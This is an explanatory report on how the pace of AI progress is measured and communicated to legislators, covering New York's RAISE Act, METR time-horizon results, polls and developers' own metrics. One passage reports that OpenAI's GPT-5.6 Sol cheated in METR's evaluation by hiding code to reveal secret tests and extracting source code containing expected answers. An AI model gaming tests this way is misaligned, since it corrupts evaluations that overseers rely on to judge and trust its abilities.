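# Communicating the Pace of AI Progress to Policymakers and the Public, and Its Effect on the Mandate for Governance

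## What it means to communicate the pace of AI progress

Communicating the pace of AI progress means telling people outside the field how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and how soon they may gain more. The audience is usually a legislature, a ministry or the general public, and the aim is usually to get governments to act in time. Most of the people who do this build or measure advanced AI, some of them at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day. Many of them believe that the capability trajectory (what AI systems can do over time, past and projected) is steeper than governments and the public realise, and that regulation comes late as a result. Researchers can check the first claim by testing AI models, but the second is about people and politics, so checking it requires polls, experiments and election results.

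### A law and its subject

New York's RAISE Act shows the difficulty. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 27 March 2025, and the Senate passed it on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Twenty-one months from introduction to taking effect is quick compared with the several years Congress can take.

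Legislators voting in June 2025 were writing rules for models that nobody had built yet, and they had to set numerical thresholds. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The final law keeps the computation threshold but replaces the cost threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, set at $500 million a year, which determines who bears the heaviest duties.

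Meanwhile the models changed. Researchers follow such change with benchmarks: a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example a hundred programming problems that each new model attempts. A score of 70% on such a set means little to a legislator, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a more tangible unit. Their time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (The model itself usually finishes much sooner.)

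Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon has had a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. If that rate held, the time horizon would double three times in the RAISE Act's twenty-one months, and the models of January 2027 would handle software tasks eight times as long as the models of March 2025 could.

METR, Kwa and colleagues' organisation, tests AI models and keeps a public log of its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added models to the log on eleven dates between the bill's introduction and Hochul's final signature, including 19 December 2025, the day she first signed. Six weeks after the final signature, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks could no longer measure the strongest models properly.

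Gounardes (2025), the bill's sponsor, told New Yorkers in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that AI "is evolving faster than any technology in human history". He gave no rate, so readers could not tell whether AI doubles some ability in seven months or seven years. It is not clear that this omission did any harm, since the bill passed.

### Three beliefs about pace

"AI is moving fast" can be a belief about how quickly models are improving now, a forecast that they will soon reach some level of capability, or a judgement that they are improving faster than they should. Poll questions often don't distinguish between these meanings, and much of the argument about what the public "knows" comes from treating an answer about one as an answer about another.

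Pollsters measure the factual belief about pace least. A direct test would ask people, for example, how much the length of tasks that models can handle has grown in the past year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. In March 2026, 51% of the US adults it surveyed said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. But the answers also depend on what people had expected, so two people with the same view of the pace will answer differently if one had expected radical change and the other only modest improvement.

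An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as "AI will be able to do most human jobs by 2035." *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked US adults for timelines directly, with questions that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now". A more careful Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), separated people who expect a development late from people who do not expect it at all. Its 1,026 respondents first said whether AI would lead to each of six developments. They then said when, but only for the developments they expected, on a scale from less than a year to more than twenty years.

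Many polls set a time frame and ask what effect AI will have within it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans about the next 20 years, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. The 71% can include people who expect the losses by 2028 and people who expect them in the 2040s. The rise may mean that people expect AI to advance sooner, or only that they have become more pessimistic about its effects.

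Headlines tend to report whether people think AI is moving too fast, and polls agree closely on this. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". YouGov (2026) found 65% for "too quickly" around the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, put the figure at 64% in late September.

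Respondents in these majorities can hold their opinion without knowing how fast AI is moving or forecasting what it will do. Saying that AI is moving "too quickly" means that its pace exceeds the fastest they would accept. A person who wants no AI at all has a limit near zero, so she can answer confidently without estimating the current pace, much less the date at which AI will do her job. Conversely, an engineer may know METR's doubling time and think the pace is about right.

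The polls contain some evidence that real respondents behave this way. In the YouGov poll where 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, only 38% rated its thinking and reasoning as equal to humans' (21%) or better (17%). Even if everyone in that 38% also said "too quickly", at least 27% of all adults objected to the pace without believing that AI had caught up with human reasoning. They may still have had a view of how fast AI was improving, since the rating covers only its present level. But the result does show that the objection does not depend on a high opinion of what AI can do.

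Quinnipiac University also asked people how much they knew about AI. About a fifth of adults said "hardly anything", and 61% of them thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 54% of those who said they knew a great deal. The question was about harm, not pace, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge, but judgements about pace probably work in a similar way. A majority for "too quickly" is therefore weak evidence that the public understands how fast AI capabilities are advancing. By the same reasoning, if the public turned out not to understand this, a majority would still think AI was moving too quickly.

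### From message to law

A message about the pace of AI progress can lead to a statute only after several steps. People have to receive the message, understand it, believe it and think it important. They then have to come to prefer some policy because of it. Politicians have to find that preference politically risky to ignore, and a legislature has to pass a law.

Measured trends matter before the first step, because they are evidence of whether the message is true. Records of briefings and surveys of officials are the useful evidence on reception. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports one such survey, run among local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Laboratory experiments provide evidence on understanding, for example by testing for exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant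 percentage. A listener with that bias can hear "doubles every seven months", repeat it correctly, and still picture much less than eightfold growth after 21 months.

Whether people believe a claim about AI progress depends on who makes it as well as what it says. Frontier developers see the next models before anyone else, but they also sell them, which gives a sceptical listener a reason to discount what they say. The evidence on this point consists of developers' statements and forecasts, along with surveys of how much people trust them.

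Survey experiments can test whether a message people believe changes what they want from government. Researchers randomly give respondents different texts, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which dated job losses from "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment, but support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and job retraining did not change. The nearer dates did not generally worry people more than the distant one. Texts about other topics, such as weapons or hacking, might have more effect on policy views.

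Even a firm preference may have little influence if the issue has low salience, meaning that it weighs little with people when they vote or set priorities. For a voter who wants AI regulated but chooses her candidate based on rents, AI regulation has no salience. Standard polls are bad at distinguishing salience from preference. Eight in ten respondents in Labow's report said the US government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but respondents can call a goal very important without giving anything up, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also gave high priority to promoting innovation.

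Salience can rise quickly after a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, writes that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview, and the cybersecurity risks that came to light with it, made the power and dangers of AI "undeniable" and left policymakers more willing to act. Claims like this one, which concerns his own company's product, can be checked against dated records of opinion and policy from before and after such events. Those records also provide evidence about the last step, enactment.

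Elections can make it risky for politicians to ignore what the public wants. A political mandate is public support that politicians recognise as authority, or pressure, to adopt a policy. Candidates who campaigned for an AI law would have a mandate if they won and their colleagues credited that law for the victory. A polling majority is not a mandate if no politician fears ignoring it. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, 23% of adults in the poll that Labow reported trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Either party would have struggled to claim a mandate on AI from those results.

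A bill can also lose substance before it is enacted. The RAISE bill would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Polk's summary, the final law relies mainly on disclosure, requiring published safety frameworks, transparency reports, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It omits the bill's whistleblower protections. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. That lobbying may explain the changes, but so may the governor's wish to align the law with California's, and the outcome alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

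Losses compound across the five steps from receiving a message to preferring a policy. If, for illustration, four in five people get through each step, then 0.8^5, or about a third, end up with the preference the message was meant to produce. But people can also form that preference without receiving any message about pace.

### Two rival assumptions

Most efforts to communicate the pace of AI progress rest on the assumption that ignorance of it holds back support for regulation. Amodei, for example, writes that people in the industry could see where the trend was going, while those who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, so most policymakers and companies saw no reason to do more than leave it alone. On this view, the obstacle comes early, when people fail to understand or believe how fast AI is progressing. If this is right, people should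 become more favourable to regulation when they learn the trajectory or watch AI do something they had thought impossible.

The rival assumption is that the public already supports AI governance, but voters don't give it priority or politicians don't act on it. In March 2026, 74% of US adults told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. Only 13% thought it was doing enough, and 13% gave no opinion, so perfect information could have added at most 26 points. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by political scientists in Gothenburg and Stockholm, reports an experiment in seven countries in which respondents weighed competing approaches to AI governance. It found strong support for regulation and a general preference for safety over innovation. If this second assumption is right, explaining doubling times better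 will change little, and the things to watch are whether voters rank the issue above others and whether any party takes it up.

"Not doing enough" is a vague complaint, however, and may hide much disagreement about what would be enough. Support for a particular law, with its costs stated, could be much lower than 74%, which would leave more room for information to increase it. The two assumptions can also both be true, for different audiences. Amodei's complaint was about policymakers and companies. He describes a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and counts it among the reasons policymakers have become more open to action. This fits the second assumption better than the first.

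Amodei concedes another obstacle, which could have remained even if legislators had accepted every point about the pace and voters had demanded action. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so even a willing legislature would have struggled to design the right rules.

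## What the measurements show and what a non-specialist can take from them

A legislator who asks how fast AI is improving will probably see METR's time-horizon chart first. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that METR's founders set out in 2023 to test leading models so that the public and policymakers could follow the pace of progress. Wall Street investors now study the chart too. Its unit, hours of human work, is easy to grasp, but METR estimates those hours statistically, and many misreadings of the chart stem from that.

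### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, though for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI model then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

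p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve through those two points has a k of about 0.58 and gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task. "Nearly five hours" and "under half an hour" are both correct, but the longer figure suits a programmer who checks everything the model produces, while the shorter one is closer to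 what an office would need if nobody checked.

Nobody publishes a 99% horizon, the figure a hospital or a payroll department might ask for. METR (2026) explains why in a note on the measure's limits. Estimating one would require about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

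The 50% series is nevertheless steep. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). The increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours amounts to almost eight doublings in about three years.

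The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long people need for them. Her post, written after she joined METR's staff, shows how the pace of progress looks from inside the field. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40, but within weeks the leading model's horizon rose from 5 hours to 12.

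METR introduced longer tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new results put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the top of Cotra's range. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so METR's measurements now cover longer tasks but are somewhat less precise.

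### One model, three headlines

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring decision. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (with a 95% interval of 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but that left no data for several of the long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, and able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work at 270.

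An editor could have written "OpenAI falls behind", "AI does nearly two weeks' work" or "AI does seven weeks' work" from the same evaluation. METR considered none of the three figures behind these headlines robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. The press covered this fairly well. Transformer led with the cheating, and eWeek put the problem in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), but a politician's speech has less room for such detail.

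### How people misread the chart

In a list of myths about the graph, Thompson quotes one of METR's own staff, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". People often mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work unattended, but it measures the difficulty of the task. Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) contains another mistake, the claim that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

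A model whose horizon doubles does not become twice as good. According to the formula, if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and the slope of its curve stayed the same, its chance of success would rise from 71% to 79% on a one-hour task and from 39% to 49% on a ten-hour task. Those gains are useful, but the model would not complete twice as many tasks of either length.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, though people also read the horizon as a 50% chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with some tasks and wastes money on others, and a buyer can't tell from the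 horizon which tasks are which.

METR based its hours on people who were new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project might need a fraction of the time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that person's work. Horizons also vary by type of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

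Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the problem is the measurement itself, not only how people read it. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are contrived because a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

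His two complaints would affect the measurements differently. If METR's human testers were slow, every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, but the doubling time is still right. Unrealistic tasks could distort the doubling time as well. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers, so models could improve faster on checkable tasks than on others.

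METR's November update gives some support to that worry. It included open-ended tasks, one of which asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models still went from "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design to "borderline above" it within a year, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

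### Scores that reach the ceiling, and scores without a unit

Other benchmarks have simpler scores and go out of date sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with problems meant to be extremely hard even for professional mathematicians. The best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for *GPT-6 Astra*.

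The rise from 5% to 98% is impressive but hard to use. Scores can't go above 100%, so the test has little room left to show what the next model adds. The rise also doesn't mean that models became twenty times better at mathematics, and the score depends on which problems the test includes. Epoch corrected the test between the two results after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different sets. The later set has only 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points.

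In the same announcement OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores that day, each using a different harness, the software that passes the model a task, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it works. The lower score is the one to compare with other companies' models, while the higher one is evidence of what Astra can do with the right support. Someone who saw 62.7% one week and 99.9% the next could easily think the model had become more intelligent, when only the harness had changed.

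Epoch addresses saturation with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. When models approach the top score on one benchmark, harder benchmarks extend the scale. The index is hard to communicate because a point on it has no everyday meaning. Epoch put GPT-5 at 150 points in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. A listener may mistake these for IQ scores, or wrongly conclude that Astra is 11% better, when zero on the scale doesn't mean zero ability.

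In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam passes on a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would correspond to 3.4 doublings, or a roughly tenfold longer horizon. Epoch's estimate that the frontier gains about 14 points a year would correspond to a doubling time of a little over four months. The agreement with METR's figures is reassuring, but ECI and the time horizon are not independent measures, since both are based largely on well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

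### Two years of legislation, four doubling times

Suppose a legislature takes 24 months to pass a bill and bring it into force, a little longer than New York needed for the RAISE Act. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) in that time. METR has published several estimates of d. Kwa and colleagues found seven months for models since 2019, with signs of a faster trend from 2024, which METR later put at perhaps four months. In January, METR (2026) revised the series using a larger set of tasks and estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. The latest estimate is the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and keeps the slope of that model's curve.

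| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | 50% horizon at the end | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 52 hours | 91% |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 308 hours | 97% |
| 3.6 months | about 100-fold | about 490 hours | 97% |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | about 1,420 hours | 99% |

At the slowest rate, when the law takes effect, models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about a week and a quarter of full-time work. At the fastest rate, those tasks take a person 36 weeks. The range is so wide because the doubling time is in the exponent, so halving it squares the growth factor. An 11-fold increase with a doubling time of seven months becomes a 116-fold increase with a doubling time of three and a half months.

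Errors in the measured horizons matter much less than an error in the slope, whose effect grows with every month of the forecast. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut amounts to about five weeks of progress.

The slope also depends on choices that reasonable people disagree about, such as where to start the trend line. A line through all models since 2019 includes years of slower growth, while a line that starts in 2024 rests on few models. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the revision, notes that METR's first estimate of the faster trend relied on six data points. The choice of success rate can also affect whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6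 slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below at 80%.

Press reports can also omit this choice. Newsroom America and Faisal both say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues' headline figure was seven months. Readers who start from four months will see little change in 3.6, while those who start from seven will conclude that the pace of progress has almost doubled.

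I expect a sceptical committee to find the last column of the table most useful, but it also shows why a longer horizon does not bring a proportional gain in usefulness. On a one-hour task, the chance of success differs by only eight percentage points between the slowest and fastest trends. On a 100-hour task, it rises from 15% to 41% under the slowest trend and to 83% under the fastest. How much the choice of trend matters to a society therefore depends on how much of its work comes in long, self-contained pieces.

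### What people see instead

Most work doesn't come in such pieces. In another post, Todd gives the example of putting up a shelf, which involves choosing a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result. Models could fail at such work even while their horizon on software tasks kept doubling.

Businesses' use of AI has grown more slowly than its measured capabilities. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have quadrupled over the same period. Productivity results are mixed even in software, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%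 but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Users don't always notice when benchmark scores improve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had very strong benchmark results when it was released in late November, but Zvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback was negative, because the model was bad at working out what people wanted. Someone who judged the pace of AI by that experience could reasonably conclude that progress had stalled.

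A speed-up would matter most in AI research itself, because faster research would produce better models sooner. Until recently, the evidence suggested a modest effect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% reduction. However, volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements by the time training took less than two minutes, so little easy progress remained.

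A newer assessment found a much larger research speed-up, so it is no longer safe to call the speed-up modest. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

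Outsiders have reasons to be cautious about relying on the newer finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself points out that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that economists have traced much of the acceleration to higher spending.

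The public and legislators also can't use the unreleased models that show the pace has increased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that from released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks only Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable.

### Do the effects lag, or do the measures overstate?

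One explanation for the contrast is that the effects are delayed. Companies need time to trust a new system, reorganise work around it and settle who is responsible when it goes wrong. If so, the curves are an early sign of changes in office work.

The other explanation is that the curves overstate practical progress, and Naam provides the best figures for this. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a human about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures include an adjustment in the models' favour. Estimates based on METR's chart and the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long.

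The 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. If the gap stays the same size, models will do on real work in mid-2028 what the chart implies they can do now. A bill introduced today that needs 24 months to take effect would come into force after that. So although the chart overstates what models can do now, a constant gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months, which gives a legislature less extra time than a 33-fold gap might suggest.

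Naam replies that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict, and if that continued, the chart would be wrong about the pace as well as the level. But four months at one company is a short record, and the same company's figures show more improvement at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the success rates would understate the improvement.

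## Developers' statements and forecasts, and how far they are believed

Much of the newest evidence about the pace of AI comes from inside the companies that build it. For example, only OpenAI has the records of how often its models succeed at its own researchers' tasks. Legislators who want to know where AI is going therefore depend partly on the people who sell it, and have to decide how much to believe them.

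### Why governments were slow, according to Amodei

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, starts from the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If these laws hold for another year or two, he writes, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Congress can take longer than that to pass a single law.

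Amodei describes policymakers who judged AI only by what it could do at the time. They had reason to, since most products don't become many times more capable within a legislative term, so what a product does today is usually a good guide to what it will do next year. To regulate early, legislators would have had to trust a projection over their own experience with chatbots, and the projection came from companies that also needed investors to believe it.

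Even a legislator who accepted the projection would have faced the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei invokes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

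Amodei says Anthropic encountered the first half of the dilemma in its own voluntary safety rules. He writes that when a company sets its requirements in advance, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own rules more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. He gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

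Faster progress leaves legislatures less time to act after a harm becomes visible. Suppose a harm becomes visible when the time horizon reaches a certain length, and very hard to control six doublings later, when the horizon is 64 times as long. A legislature has 42 months to act if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 24 if it doubles every four. New York needed 21 months for the RAISE Act.

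Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct later. Amodei similarly describes Anthropic's earlier proposals for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs as ways to keep options open or give warning of what was coming. He says the proposals were not enough, but felt like all that was possible.

On this account, poor communication can explain only part of the delay. If nobody in 2023 could have written good binding rules, convincing every legislator of the trend might have brought transparency laws forward by a couple of years, but not the stricter rules that Amodei wants now.

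Amodei wants regulation now because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and defenders now struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Legislators can understand this without a projection. Security engineers can confirm that a flaw is real, and a law can specify what developers must test for. Amodei proposes regulating the strongest models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release.

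If he is right about Mythos, though, a demonstration changed people's minds after explanations of the trend had failed to. His other worries are still based on projections. He thinks biological risks may come soon and serious risks from AI acting on its own may follow soon after. He also fears that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

### What only developers can see

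Developers know about progress early partly because they use new models themselves. They often do so for their own research before releasing the models, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Developers also know how much work the models do, how often staff have to step in, and whether research is speeding up.

Outsiders have to work with proxies, and Todd uses benchmark scores, company revenue and the price of computing power. He reasons that this price should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. But it can also rise because many new customers arrive at once, so this evidence is indirect.

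Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute to publish some of what the company learns. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute's staff of engineers, economists and social scientists. In the announcement, Anthropic said the Institute had information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would report it candidly. In the same post, the company said it was expanding its public policy team and opening an office in Washington. Legislators may well hear from both the Institute and the policy team, and won't necessarily treat the research as separate from the lobbying.

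Anthropic (2026) set out the Institute's research agenda on 7 May and promised more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work. It also wants to know which measurements could give early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Another question is how company leaders and governments could rehearse for it.

### Companies measuring themselves

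A month later Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the job still takes 55% of the original time, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder applies the law to Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

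Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with AI. The median answer was about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR is sceptical even of those. Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, because METR asked about the value of people's work while Anthropic asked about output, and Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than most people could use.

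For some measurements, Anthropic used Claude as the judge. In one test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The suggestion from Anthropic's best model was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

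Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so those percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The rise between models is more informative, although the judge is itself a Claude model and may favour answers that resemble its own.

On 17 September the company published its R&D Automation Index, which rates its AI research and development as a whole. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4 ("leads") by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

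"Leads" is an unfortunate label for AL4, because a person still decides what the task is, and Claude does most of it from a general instruction under that person's supervision. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the same work as "driven by its Claude chatbot". A hurried reader could conclude that AI sets the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* was more careful and explained that Claude can't build its successor independently.

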